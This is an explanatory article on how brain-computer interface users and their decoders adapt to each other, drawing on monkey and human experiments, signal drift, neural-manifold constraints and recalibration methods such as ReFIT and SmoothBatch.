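# Co-adaptation between users and decoders in brain-computer interfaces and shared autonomy

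## What is a decoder, and why do both it and its user change?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity, and an algorithm called the decoder converts it into commands for a device, such as a cursor on a screen, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. Researchers develop BCIs mainly for people with paralysis, whose intentions to move no longer reach their muscles. Engineers fit the decoder to each user because no two brains or bodies produce the same signals, and the user learns to produce signals that work well with that decoder. Co-adaptation occurs when both change over the same period, each in response to the other. It also occurs in devices that read muscle activity and in robots that share control with an operator.

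Few people have implants, although electrode arrays entered human trials in 2004. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) reported that China's medical regulator approved the NEO implant on 13 March 2026, making it the first implanted BCI that doctors could prescribe outside a trial, and that surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial operation on 13 July. NEO has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain, and its user controls a glove that closes the hand. The Chinese trade report *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026) said that doctors had written 12 prescriptions for NEO by mid-November, and that about 120 people in China, including trial participants from several teams, had carried any BCI implant for more than a month. *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink* (康, 2026) noted that Neuralink, the American company, had about 26 trial participants by June. In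 September its competitor Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to speak with her grandchildren by phone. Interfaces that need no surgery are already consumer products, including wristbands such as the Meta Neural Band, which lets wearers control electronics through slight finger movements (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

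### The closed loop

Sorrell, Rule and O'Leary (2021), in *Brain–Machine Interfaces*, describe a BCI in terms from control engineering. The brain is the controller, the cursor or robot is the "plant" it controls, and the decoder is the interface between them.

Suppose a person with tetraplegia wants to move a cursor to an icon on the right of the screen. The person attempts or imagines a hand movement to the right, and neurons in the motor cortex change their firing rates. Electrodes pick up part of this activity, and a computer reduces it to a list of numbers, such as how many electrical spikes each electrode registered in the last 20 milliseconds. The decoder converts the list into a velocity, and the cursor moves. This is called closed-loop operation because the person sees the cursor's movement at once and can correct it with the next attempt. The mapping from what the person intends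 to the signals they produce is called the encoder.

Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* that vision is the only feedback in the vast majority of motor BCIs. An intact arm also has sensors in its muscles and joints that signal its position, and the spinal cord helps to stabilise it. Vision is slower than these signals and carries less information, so a BCI user often corrects an error some time after it began.

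A decoder's input depends on where the sensors are. The standard implant in human studies is an array of 64 to 100 silicon needles, each 1.5 millimetres long, which record from individual neurons and small groups of them. According to *A roadmap to navigate the future of neural engineering* (Grill, Chestek and colleagues, 2026), such an array more often has 20 useful channels than 100, and its signals decline over the years. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, up to several centimetres from the neurons, and mostly picks up the currents of large groups of them that are active in synchrony. Users of an EEG interface therefore often perform a mental task, such as imagining moving the left or right hand, which changes the rhythms over the motor cortex in a way an algorithm can detect. Electrode grids on the surface of the brain fall between needle arrays and EEG in both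 risk and detail.

Electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity rather than brain activity. In the University of Washington experiment that Gillam describes, participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and used a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen. A decoder converted their muscle contractions into cursor velocity. The decoder changed during the task, while the participants learned which contractions worked.

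In shared autonomy, the machine also supplies part of the action. The operator may steer with a joystick, muscle signals or a BCI, and the robot combines that input with its own sensor readings and an estimate of the operator's goal, for instance to line up its gripper with a cup. Some BCIs already let the robot handle the fine control that needs fast feedback. The operator then sees and reacts to a mixture of their own command and the machine's.

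### Linear and Kalman decoders

The simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

y = Du

Here u is the list of signals at one moment, y is the command and D is a table of weights, one for each pairing of a signal with a command dimension. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed five years of recordings from one trial participant, T5, who moved a cursor with a linear decoder. T5 had two 96-channel arrays. With one signal per channel, D would have two rows (horizontal and vertical velocity) and 192 columns, or 384 weights.

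A sum this simple works because many motor-cortex neurons have a preferred direction. Each of these neurons fires fastest when the person intends to move that way, and its rate falls off roughly as the cosine of the angle between the preferred and intended directions. Subtracting each neuron's baseline rate and adding up the weighted remainders therefore gives approximately the direction the person wants to go. Neurons also tend to vary together, so a recorded group usually produces only a small set of joint activity patterns, called its neural manifold. Because of this redundancy, a small, more or less random sample of neurons is enough for control, and many different choices of D work about equally well.

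If the encoder is roughly linear too, we can write u = Ex, where x is the intended velocity and E describes how the person turns intentions into signals. Then y = DEx, and control is exact when DE is the identity matrix. Accuracy depends only on the product DE, so changing D, E, or both can fix a poor match between them.

A Kalman filter estimates velocity from its previous estimate as well as the current signals. It contains one model of how velocity tends to change from one moment to the next and another of how the signals depend on velocity. At each step, the filter predicts the new velocity from the previous one, calculates the signals that velocity should have produced, and compares them with the signals that arrived. It then corrects its prediction in proportion to the difference, with a larger correction when the signals are more reliable. Once the filter has settled, the calculation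 reduces to y(t) = My(t−1) + Ku(t), a linear decoder whose output is smoother because it depends partly on the previous output. The method is optimal if both models are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Grill and colleagues write that BCI research relied mainly on Kalman filters for its first decade or more, and that all the recent high-performance results came from neural networks. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but they also need fitting to a particular person.

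### Why a fitted decoder stops fitting

To fit D, researchers need examples of signals paired with what the user was trying to do when producing them. A person with paralysis cannot show this intention by moving, so the system has to assume it, and the assumption is called an intention label. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* describes a typical session. Participants first watched a cursor move to its targets by itself and imagined or attempted the same movements. This is called open-loop recording because nothing the participants did affected the cursor. The researchers fitted a decoder to these data, let the participants steer with some computer assistance, refitted the decoder to the new data, and then kept it fixed for the test.

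The refitting is necessary because people produce different signals once they are in control. In open loop there is no error to correct, but in closed loop the person pushes back when the cursor drifts, so the signals contain the correction as well as the original aim. Practice can also alter the apparent preferred directions of neurons as the motor system compensates for a bias in the decoder. *Real-time EEG-based brain-computer interface to a virtual avatar enhances cortical involvement*, which refitted its decoder every minute, found in scalp recordings that brain activity changed substantially when people on a treadmill took over control of a walking avatar.

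The best settings change too. Heavy filtering removes noise and looks good on recorded data, but it delays the cursor, and a user who can see an error will usually do better with a fast, somewhat noisy cursor. Sorrell and colleagues reproduce a simulation, based on a model of how users steer, in which mean movement time was 9.17 seconds with a decoder calibrated in open loop, 6.39 seconds after recalibration in closed loop, and 4.89 seconds with the parameters that the model identified as optimal. These reaches were simulated, but the team that built the model also used it to design a decoder that did better in tests with people. Refitting a decoder to closed-loop data therefore improves it but does not necessarily produce the best one.

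A decoder that fits well today will fit less well later. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) defines model drift as a change in the relationship between the recorded signals and the person's motor intention. The causes of drift include tiny movements of the array, tissue reactions, ageing electrodes and changes in the neurons. Grill and colleagues report that the recorded size of a single neuron's spike changes by an average of 35% from one day to the next.

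Wilson and colleagues separate two kinds of drift. Baseline shifts raise or lower a channel's average activity, sometimes within minutes, and push the cursor steadily in one direction. After one to two weeks, the median push was about 79% as strong as the signal T5 generated at full effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can correct most of this by updating the averages. Changes in preferred direction are harder to correct because they make the decoder's weights wrong. Decoder weights fitted to different parts of the same session differed by about 41°, though some of that is presumably estimation noise. For sessions one to two weeks apart, the difference was 71°, and the share of variance the decoder explained (R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

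Those figures come from applying old decoders to stored recordings of one person, who had no chance to compensate. Pun and colleagues studied people who kept using a fixed decoder, one whose parameters stay the same. Participant T11 used a neural network decoder for 142 days. For the first three months, the median angle between the direction T11 presumably intended and the direction the decoder produced was 26.8°. In the later sessions it was 88.4°, close to the 90° average of a cursor moving at random. T5, with a linear decoder, went from 39.6° to 58.8° within 28 days. Both participants' control improved briefly during the decline. Drift can therefore take days or months to ruin control, depending on the person and probably on the decoder.

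Pun and colleagues also count the user's learning and changes of mental strategy as causes of drift. This is a problem for an algorithm that refits D, because an electrode that has shifted by a few micrometres and a person who has found a better way to move the cursor both appear in the data as a changed relationship between signals and intention.

### The two-learner problem

Suppose a user wants the cursor to move at velocity 1 and produces two signals, u = (0.8, 0.1). A decoder with weights D = (1, −0.5) outputs 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too slow.

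The user can correct the error alone by raising the first signal to 1.05. The decoder can also correct it alone, if an update raises its first weight to 1.3125. Either correction is exactly right if the other side doesn't change. If both happen at once, the output is 1.05 × 1.3125 − 0.05, or about 1.33, and the error grows from 0.25 to 0.33.

| Who changes | First signal | First weight | Output |
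|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| User only | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder only | 0.8 | 1.3125 | 1 |
| Both | 1.05 | 1.3125 | 1.33 |
| Both, once more | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row follows the same logic. The cursor is now too fast, so the user's full correction brings the first signal back to 0.8 and the decoder's full correction brings its weight back to 1. Both are then back where they started, and the cycle would repeat forever. If each side makes only half of its correction, the first round gives 0.925 × 1.15625 − 0.05, or about 1.02, which nearly removes the error. A learner's learning rate is how far it moves at each update, and the example shows why one side's best rate depends on the other's.

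Any pair whose first signal and first weight multiply to 1.05 gives a perfect output, so a strong signal with a small weight works as well as a weak signal with a large one. The cursor moves identically in both cases, but the person has to work much harder to produce the strong signal.

Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, call this the two-learner problem and compare it to a game between two players. Engineers know the decoder completely and can choose how it updates, but they can influence the user only through the decoder and the feedback. Real users also differ from the one in the example. They do not know D, they notice errors late, and their signals are noisy. They also get tired or lose interest, which models of co-adaptation often leave out.

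Researchers have tried training the user, the decoder, or both. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz rewarded monkeys with food for raising the firing rate of single neurons in the motor cortex, and they learned to do it at will. Much of the EEG work of the 2000s instead trained the decoder, fitting a classifier to recordings of each person's imagined movements so that newcomers could start without long practice. But Madduri and colleagues cite an EEG study of 168 novices in which 22% could not achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they could not vary the features it relied on. In 2002 Dawn Taylor, Stephen Tillery and Andrew Schwartz trained both. Their monkeys practised moving a cursor in three dimensions while an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the decoder to the changing activity of the neurons. When both change together, better cursor control does not by itself show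 how much of the gain came from the animal and how much from the algorithm.

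## How much can people learn when the decoder stays fixed?

Holding the decoder constant removes this ambiguity, because any lasting improvement then has to come from the user. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, did this with two macaque monkeys for up to 19 days. They also had to keep the decoder's input stable. Their electrodes recorded 75 to 100 neurons a day in each animal, but the decoder used only 15 in monkey P and 10 in monkey R, whose signals looked the same from day to day.

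### Weeks of practice with one decoder

Each monkey first moved its arm in a robotic exoskeleton to move a cursor from the centre of a circle to one of eight targets around it. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to the motor-cortex activity recorded during these movements. They then restrained the arm and let the decoder drive the cursor. The monkey had 10 seconds to reach each target.

At first the cursor meandered. Both monkeys improved with about two hours of practice a day, and monkey P's performance levelled off after day 8. Eventually they were accurate within the first five minutes of a session, which suggests that they remembered the skill overnight. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, a reanalysis of the same two animals, treats their first 2,250 trials as the learning period.

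The neurons' preferred directions stabilized as performance did. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of monkey P's 15 neurons showed no significant change in preferred direction. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable set a "prosthetic motor map". Control depended on the whole group of neurons, since disconnecting three at random cut accuracy by more than half. It also depended on the decoder's exact weights. Performance dropped when the researchers swapped in a decoder fitted to a different day's arm movements, and it recovered quickly once they restored the old one.

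In one test, the researchers randomly reassigned the weights of a decoder that read 41 of monkey P's neurons, so that its output no longer tracked the arm. With this shuffled decoder, the monkey still reached 94% of its targets from the third to the eighth day of practice, in 2.5 seconds on average. A user can therefore learn a decoder that does not resemble natural movement, although this result comes from one animal.

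A monkey could also stay skilled with two decoders. Ganguly and Carmena gave one animal a new decoder alongside the one it had practised for 19 days, and used different target colours to show which was active. By the fourth day it succeeded on 97.5% of trials with one and 99% with the other, and 9 of the 15 neurons had different preferred directions under the two. When they instead refitted the decoder every day, no stable map formed in the time available.

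Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the experiment, accepts that the monkeys learned but doubts the account of what changed in their brains. His main objection is that the decoder ties each neuron to a direction. Suppose the decoder adds a neuron's firing rate to the cursor's rightward position. The cursor will tend to be further right when that neuron fires more, so a researcher who plots firing against cursor direction will conclude that the neuron prefers rightward movement, even if it fires at random. If two neurons tend to fire together, each also takes on part of the other's apparent direction. The "map" could therefore partly reflect the decoder's weights and the correlations between neurons.

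Lebedev also objects to the timing of the measurements. The decoder used the previous second of activity in ten steps, whereas Ganguly and Carmena measured preferred directions over windows of 200 milliseconds and two seconds. Because the cursor's path straightened with practice, comparing early and late days mixes changes in the neurons with changes in the path. He adds that the monkeys may have pressed against the arm restraint to drive the cursor. Ganguly and Carmena report that neither animal moved its arm, but they did not publish the muscle recordings that could rule out pressing.

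These objections weaken the evidence for a particular kind of change in the neurons, but they do not affect the success rates, the monkeys' accuracy at the start of each session or the drop in performance when the decoder changed. If the monkeys did press against the restraint, though, they relied on a strategy that many people with paralysis could not use.

### Changing the decoder on purpose

Researchers can learn more about what the user changes by giving the user a working decoder and then altering it. In *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm* (2008), Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues altered how the decoder interpreted some of the neurons that monkeys were using to move a cursor. Those neurons then pushed the cursor in the wrong direction, and the monkeys had to compensate.

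They could do so in several ways. The simplest is re-aiming, in which the user aims somewhere other than the target so that the error carries the cursor back to it. Suppose the original decoder is exact, so that DE is the identity matrix, and the researchers then rotate its whole output by 30°. If R stands for the rotation, the cursor's velocity is

y = RDEx = Rx

and every movement misses by 30°. If the user aims at R⁻¹x instead, which is the intended direction turned 30° the other way, the output is RR⁻¹x = x. Every neuron still responds to the aim as it did before. The user could also change individual neurons, either by giving a neuron a new preferred direction (remapping) or by changing how strongly its firing varies with direction (reweighting).

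Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) review these experiments in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* and conclude that the brain can counteract such rotations within tens to hundreds of trials, mostly by re-aiming. When researchers alter only some of the neurons, as Jarosiewicz and colleagues did, most of the resulting change is shared by all the neurons, and a smaller part is specific to the altered ones.

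In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025) tested a rotation that affected all the controlling neurons. Two monkeys moved a cursor in three-dimensional virtual reality, and the researchers rotated its path by 30° for 300 trials. The error began near 30° and shrank with practice. When the researchers removed the rotation, the cursor curved the opposite way, an after-effect showing that the monkeys had changed their commands. Neurons not connected to the decoder also changed, including some in the parietal cortex, a region further back in the brain that helps plan movements. Re-aiming would produce this pattern, because a new aim alters every neuron that responds to aim.

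Re-aiming helps less when the decoder has no simple relationship to the user's natural activity. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, the decoder made each of four chosen neurons push the cursor up, down, left or right, regardless of the direction it naturally preferred. In all eight cases, across two monkeys, the four neurons strengthened their responses on average, and their preferred directions shifted on average towards the ones the decoder had assigned. The preferred directions of other neurons rotated together, a sign of re-aiming, in only one case.

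### Decoders inside and outside the neural manifold

A monkey can learn some new decoders in an hour but not others. One explanation is the neural manifold, the recorded neurons' usual patterns of joint activity. Suppose two neurons' firing rates rise and fall together and are always equal. A decoder that adds the rates lets the monkey control a cursor. If researchers flip both signs, so that more activity moves the cursor left instead of right, the monkey only has to aim the other way. But if the decoder subtracts one rate from the other, the result is always zero, and the monkey can move the cursor only by learning to fire one neuron without the other, a pattern outside the manifold.

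Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested this with two monkeys and 85 to 91 recording channels in the motor cortex. Each day began with a calibration in which they identified ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of the variation the channels shared. Their decoder then worked in two steps:

1. It converted the 85 to 91 signals into the strengths of the ten patterns.
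2. A Kalman filter converted those ten strengths into horizontal and vertical cursor velocity.

The researchers built new decoders inside the manifold by changing the second step, so that the same ten patterns still controlled the cursor but each pushed it in a different direction. They built decoders outside the manifold by changing the first step, so that the cursor responded to combinations of neural activity that did not normally occur. In each session, the monkey used the original decoder and then one of the altered ones. Both kinds made control much worse at first, and the monkey then had several hundred trials to recover.

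The researchers scored recovery in each session using success rate and speed, where 0 meant no recovery and 1 meant a return to the monkey's performance with the original decoder. Over 42 sessions with decoders inside the manifold, both monkeys regained good control. Over 54 sessions with decoders outside it, they recovered much less, and performance usually stayed poor. When the original decoder returned, the monkeys showed an after-effect only if the altered decoder had been inside the manifold, which is further evidence that they had learned little with decoders outside it. The monkeys did not get better at learning unfamiliar decoders over the course of the study.

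Because outside-manifold decoders might have been harder for some other reason, Sadtler and colleagues matched them with within-manifold decoders on how much they disrupted control at first, how far they departed from the original decoder, and how much individual neurons' preferred directions would have to change. The monkeys' hands hardly moved with either kind. The researchers chose ten patterns because the estimated number averaged about ten, though it ranged from 4 to 16 between days and most of the shared variation lay in the first few. The main limit of the experiment is that each decoder was used for only one session.

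### Old patterns first, new patterns later

Even inside the manifold, the monkeys rarely got back to their original level. The same group looked for the reason in 48 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys, and compared the recordings with three ways of learning:

- **Realignment:** the monkey produces whatever patterns work best with the new decoder, including ones it has not used before.
- **Rescaling:** it varies a pattern more if the new decoder gives that pattern less influence, and less if the decoder gives it more.
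- **Reassociation:** it keeps the patterns it already had and uses them for different movements.

Reassociation fitted the recordings. After learning, the set of patterns was almost the same as before, but a pattern that had accompanied an attempt to move left might now accompany an attempt to move up. Reassociation also predicted how fast the monkeys could reach the targets afterwards, whereas realignment would have made them considerably faster. Short practice thus seems to let the user choose among existing patterns, which may not include the best one for the new decoder. Realignment may still have made a small contribution, since sessions with more learning showed slight changes in that direction.

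Longer practice can add new patterns of neural activity. Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days with decoders that required unfamiliar activity. According to the summary quoted in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), the animals began to produce new patterns that let them control the cursor. University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes the link between the patterns and the skill as causal. Causation is easier to establish with a BCI than with an arm because the researchers wrote the decoder and can calculate exactly how each pattern moves the cursor. So the limit that Sadtler and colleagues found is a limit on what a monkey can learn in a day.

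During slower learning, the brain also appears to distinguish the neurons the decoder reads from those it doesn't. Dadarlat and colleagues describe experiments in which neurons connected to the decoder gradually came to behave differently from their immediate neighbours. Users cannot directly know which neurons the electrodes have picked up, so the brain must learn this by trial and error. This learning develops over days and may depend on sleep. It also requires more than the motor cortex. When researchers blocked plasticity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, animals could no longer learn to use a decoder that read only motor-cortex neurons.

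### The trace that learning leaves

Learning a new decoder also changes the signals a user produces with the old one. *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2024) analysed 43 sessions in which three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one inside the manifold, and then returned to the familiar one. The new decoder did not control the cursor in the last block, but the researchers could still calculate from the recorded activity where it would have moved the cursor.

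After learning, the monkeys' neural activity with the familiar decoder was better suited to the new one. Applied to this activity, the new decoder would have moved the cursor towards one example target 14.5 millimetres per second faster than before learning. Losey and colleagues call this change a memory trace. It was still present after long spells with the familiar decoder, and was just as strong when the monkeys performed well as when they performed badly. It was larger where the monkeys had learned more. The third monkey, which generally learned less than the others, showed no reliable trace across its targets.

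The trace can coexist with good control because many different signals produce the same cursor movement. For example, a familiar decoder with weights (1, −0.5) turns the signals (0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0.5) into the same output, 0.75, so the cursor moves identically. A new decoder with weights (0.5, 1) turns the first pair into 0.5 and the second into 1. A user who moves from the first pair to the second therefore improves on the new decoder without changing how the cursor moves under the familiar one. Losey and colleagues found most of the trace in changes of this sort, which the familiar decoder does not convert into movement.

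The trace may help a user relearn the new decoder faster, but the experiment did not test this and covered only about the first hour after learning. The experiment does show that a user's signals can change for reasons that are unrelated to the current task and cannot be detected by watching the cursor.

### Why some decoders are hard to learn

Models of neural circuits suggest several reasons why decoders outside the manifold are harder to learn than those inside it. KTH's *Why the brain can only learn so much* describes Wärnberg and Kumar's calculation that a network can easily recombine its basic patterns, but that adding a new one requires "a massive – if not complete – rewiring" of connections. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* attributes more of the difficulty to the error signal. To improve, the network must also learn how to change its activity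 when the cursor misses. It learns this correction poorly for a decoder outside the manifold, though training in small steps helps.

More recent simulations keep the connections within the motor cortex fixed and let learning change only the inputs from the rest of the brain, which makes learning faster. The motor cortex has trillions of connections, and the brain has no access to the decoder's weights, so adjusting each connection by trial and error would take far more than a few hundred trials. A motor command has only a few variables, such as the direction and speed of the intended movement, and trial and error can search those quickly. A simulated learner that re-aims by adjusting just two such variables finds good solutions for decoders inside the manifold and poor ones for decoders outside it.

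Monkeys learn some decoders inside the manifold much better than others. Simulations that include visual feedback suggest that part of this variation comes from the circuit's dynamics. Each moment's activity partly determines the next, so inputs can push the activity more easily in some directions than in others, a property called controllability. Of two decoders that fit the manifold equally well, the one that relies on hard-to-reach activity will take longer to learn. In these simulations, training only the inputs improved the success rate more than twice as much for the typical decoder inside the manifold as for the typical one outside it. If the models are right, engineers could estimate how hard a decoder will be to learn before giving it to anyone, but the evidence so far comes mostly from simulated networks.

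### What people have learned

People can describe their strategies, unlike monkeys. *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a woman with tetraplegia who had an electrode array in her parietal cortex. In each session, the researchers chose one neuron that fired more when she attempted to move her wrist towards one of two targets, and she used it to control the feedback position. She chose the correct target in 89% of trials. They then reversed the rule, so that the neuron had to fire more for the other target.

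Her accuracy fell to 21%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because she was still mostly aiming at the target. In the third session she found that she could raise it to 84% by attempting to move her wrist the opposite way. When she changed her aim, 80 of the 91 neurons that distinguished the targets but did not control the feedback also reversed their preference. In a task with two neurons, she again found aims that worked and reached 78% accuracy. But when the researchers designed a rule that no change of aim could satisfy, she did not learn it within about an hour. This matches the monkeys' failure with decoders outside the manifold, though it comes from one person. Dadarlat and colleagues also note that learning in the parietal cortex seems to rely more on re-aiming than learning in the motor cortex does.

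Knowing which errors a decoder makes does not always help users correct them. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed a participant, NS, whose decoder tried to identify which finger she was attempting to move. She knew which fingers it confused, but the signals for those fingers grew no more distinct over weeks. She saw only the decoder's final choice, after a delay. Her experience suggests that users may learn little from practice without continuous feedback.

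Several studies of scalp recordings report gains with decoders that stayed mostly the same. In *The Effect of User Learning for Online EEG Decoding*, Ceradini, Tortora and colleagues (2025) trained people over several sessions to control a device by attempting upper-limb movements. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the system detects every real movement and no false ones. The average score rose from 0.58 in the first session to 0.84 in the last, and the spread between people halved. Only some participants performed stably without recalibration between sessions, so part of the average gain may come from changes to the decoder.

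*Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* describes a competitor in the Cybathlon, a contest for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. After more than a year without using his EEG interface, he returned to training at his previous level with no recalibration. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* found that practice with a fixed decoder reshaped people's scalp activity, but practice with a constantly recalibrated one did not.

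How fast a person learns therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the decoder responds to patterns they can already produce. If it does, they may need minutes to hours. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice improved their control of a device driven by a single neuron within about 40 trials (seven minutes). If the decoder requires new patterns, monkeys take days to learn, and nobody has shown how much people can learn with weeks of practice. The best human results come from people who learned to aim differently or practised for a long time with a fixed decoder.

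All of this assumes that the neural signals stay stable. Ganguly and Carmena chose neurons that did not change, and most experiments with altered decoders lasted a few hours. People with implants also have to cope with signal drift, and T11's control deteriorated despite months of practice with a fixed decoder.

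## How does a decoder adapt when the user's goal is known?

Researchers usually correct for signal drift by refitting the decoder. Bishop (2014) noted that researchers retrained almost all implanted BCIs every day, using trials in which they knew the target of each movement. This might take only minutes, but Bishop expected people who depend on a BCI to find it burdensome to repeat a task every day before using the device.

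Closed-loop decoder adaptation updates a decoder's parameters while the user is using it. It is easiest during calibration, when the experimenter sets the target and the system can infer what the user was probably trying to do.

### The calibration cycle

Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. The screen shows a target, and the user tries to move the cursor to it with the current decoder.
2. The computer stores the signals u at each time step, together with the positions of the cursor and the target.
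3. It gives each time step an intention label x̂, the velocity that a competent user would have wanted. This usually points straight at the target.
4. It looks for weights that bring the decoder's output for the stored signals as close as possible to the labels.
5. The new weights replace the old ones, or the computer blends the two.

For a linear decoder, step 4 can be ordinary least squares. The computer minimises the sum of |x̂ − Du|² over all stored time steps, and the solution is

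D = (Σ x̂uᵀ)(Σ uuᵀ)⁻¹

The first sum measures which signals accompanied which labels. The second corrects for signals that are large or that rise and fall together.

The computer can also take a small step from the old weights:

D_new = D + α(x̂ − Du)uᵀ

Here α is the decoder's learning rate. In the earlier example, the user wanted velocity 1 and produced u = (0.8, 0.1), which the decoder D = (1, −0.5) mapped to 0.75. If the label is 1, the error is 0.25. With α = 0.5, the weights become (1.1, −0.4875), and the same signals now give 0.83.

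Neither formula includes the user's real intention x. The decoder can only learn to match the label x̂, so its quality depends on how well x̂ approximates x.

### Starting from random weights

Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz developed their method for users whose arm movements can't be recorded first. In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (2002), they reported that it let monkeys make long sequences of movements with far fewer neurons than expected.

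The decoder is a weighted sum with three weights for each neuron, one per dimension. Earlier methods set these weights to the neuron's preferred direction during arm movements. Taylor's team started with random weights and repeatedly adjusted them using the difference between where the cursor was and where it should have been. A neuron that fired most for targets on the right gradually gained a large rightward weight.

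*The general utility of a neuroprosthetic device under direct cortical control*, by Helms Tillery, Taylor and Schwartz, describes a later experiment with the same method and about 40 neurons. Control was poor at the start of each day, but after five to ten minutes the cursor moved reasonably steadily. The monkey then used the decoder to steer a robotic arm. It reached nearly all its targets, and in a typical session of 30 to 40 minutes it collected about 100 pieces of food in 140 attempts. The algorithm gave more weight to neurons with clearer tuning and to those covering directions that few others covered. The neurons' preferred directions under brain control were largely unrelated to those during arm movements, so a decoder fitted to arm movements would have started from the wrong values.

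In the 2002 experiment, two monkeys had a hit rate of 49% when they could see the cursor they were controlling, compared with 27% for paths reconstructed without feedback, according to the University of Washington lecture slides *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*. This comparison measures the value of seeing the cursor but does not isolate the effect of adapting the decoder.

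### Turning the velocities towards the target

In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) introduced the recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter (ReFIT). They trained it in two stages with two monkeys, each with a 96-electrode array.

In the first stage, a monkey moved the cursor with its arm, typically to about 500 targets, and the researchers fitted an ordinary Kalman filter to the recordings. In the second stage, the monkey controlled the cursor with that filter. The researchers then changed the velocities in the second set of recordings before refitting. If p is the cursor's position, g the target's position and v the velocity that the filter produced, the label was

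x̂ = |v| (g − p) / |g − p|

The formula keeps the cursor's speed and turns its direction towards the target. If the target is directly to the right and the cursor moves at v = (3, 4) centimetres per second, its speed is 5, so the label is (5, 0). When the cursor was inside the target, the label was zero, because the monkey had to hold the cursor still there for half a second to get its reward.

Relabelling pairs the monkey's signals with the movement it presumably wanted. Without this step, the refitted filter would have learned to reproduce the first filter's errors. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* applies relabelling in one dimension. Monkeys bent and straightened virtual fingers, and relabelling reversed any velocity that pointed away from the target.

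The system used the target only to make labels. During normal control, the filter had no information about where the targets were.

With ReFIT, the monkeys reached targets at 75–85% of the speed of their own arms, and at least twice as fast as with the ordinary Kalman filter. Most of the difference was in stopping at the target. The ordinary filter brought the cursor there only slightly later, but the cursor often overshot and needed several passes. Performance stayed steady over 280 days, although the researchers trained a new decoder each day. In six further sessions, the monkeys' arms were restrained and the first stage used recordings of them watching an automatic cursor. The results were similar, which matters for people who cannot move.

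Gilja and colleagues also changed the filter to account for the effect of the cursor's position on neural activity, so the doubling in speed reflects both changes. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* gives a closer estimate of what the second stage adds. Two monkeys used a neural network decoder over three days, and retraining the network on relabelled data improved performance by 35%. However, the retraining data came from closed-loop recordings, so the improvement may not be due to the corrected labels alone.

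The method also transferred to people. In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*, Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues (2015) adapted the system developed in monkeys for two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

### Blending old and new parameters

ReFIT refits the decoder once, after a few hundred movements. If the first decoder is very poor, the user may be unable to produce useful recordings with it. SmoothBatch, which Amy Orsborn and colleagues introduced in 2012, updates the decoder every one to two minutes. It estimates a fresh set of parameters P̂ from the latest batch of data and averages it with the current set:

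P_new = ρP_old + (1 − ρ)P̂

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the old decoder keeps in each update. If ρ = 0.8, the starting parameters carry 80% of the weight after one update but only 11% after ten. A single bad batch therefore has limited influence, and the influence of a poor starting decoder fades quickly.

Orsborn's team tested the method with one monkey, starting from decoders of different quality. The monkey's rate of successful reaches rose from about 0.02 per minute to more than eight per minute after an average of 13 minutes, regardless of the starting decoder. Performance stayed high when the updates stopped. The monkey was practising throughout, so some of the gain may have come from its own learning.

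Laboratories still calibrate in much the same way. *Distinct neural representations during a brain-machine interface and manual reaching task* used SmoothBatch with one monkey, then held the decoder fixed during the experiment. *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control* trained a ReFIT filter to move a virtual finger and wrist, starting from an average of 480 trials of hand movement. *Less is more* describes a ReFIT filter and a simpler decoder, a weighted sum with an offset, that researchers calibrate while the computer assists the user. Neural networks, which have since replaced Kalman filters in the best systems, also benefit from training on assumed intentions, as the finger experiment with a neural network showed.

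### Adaptive classifiers for scalp recordings

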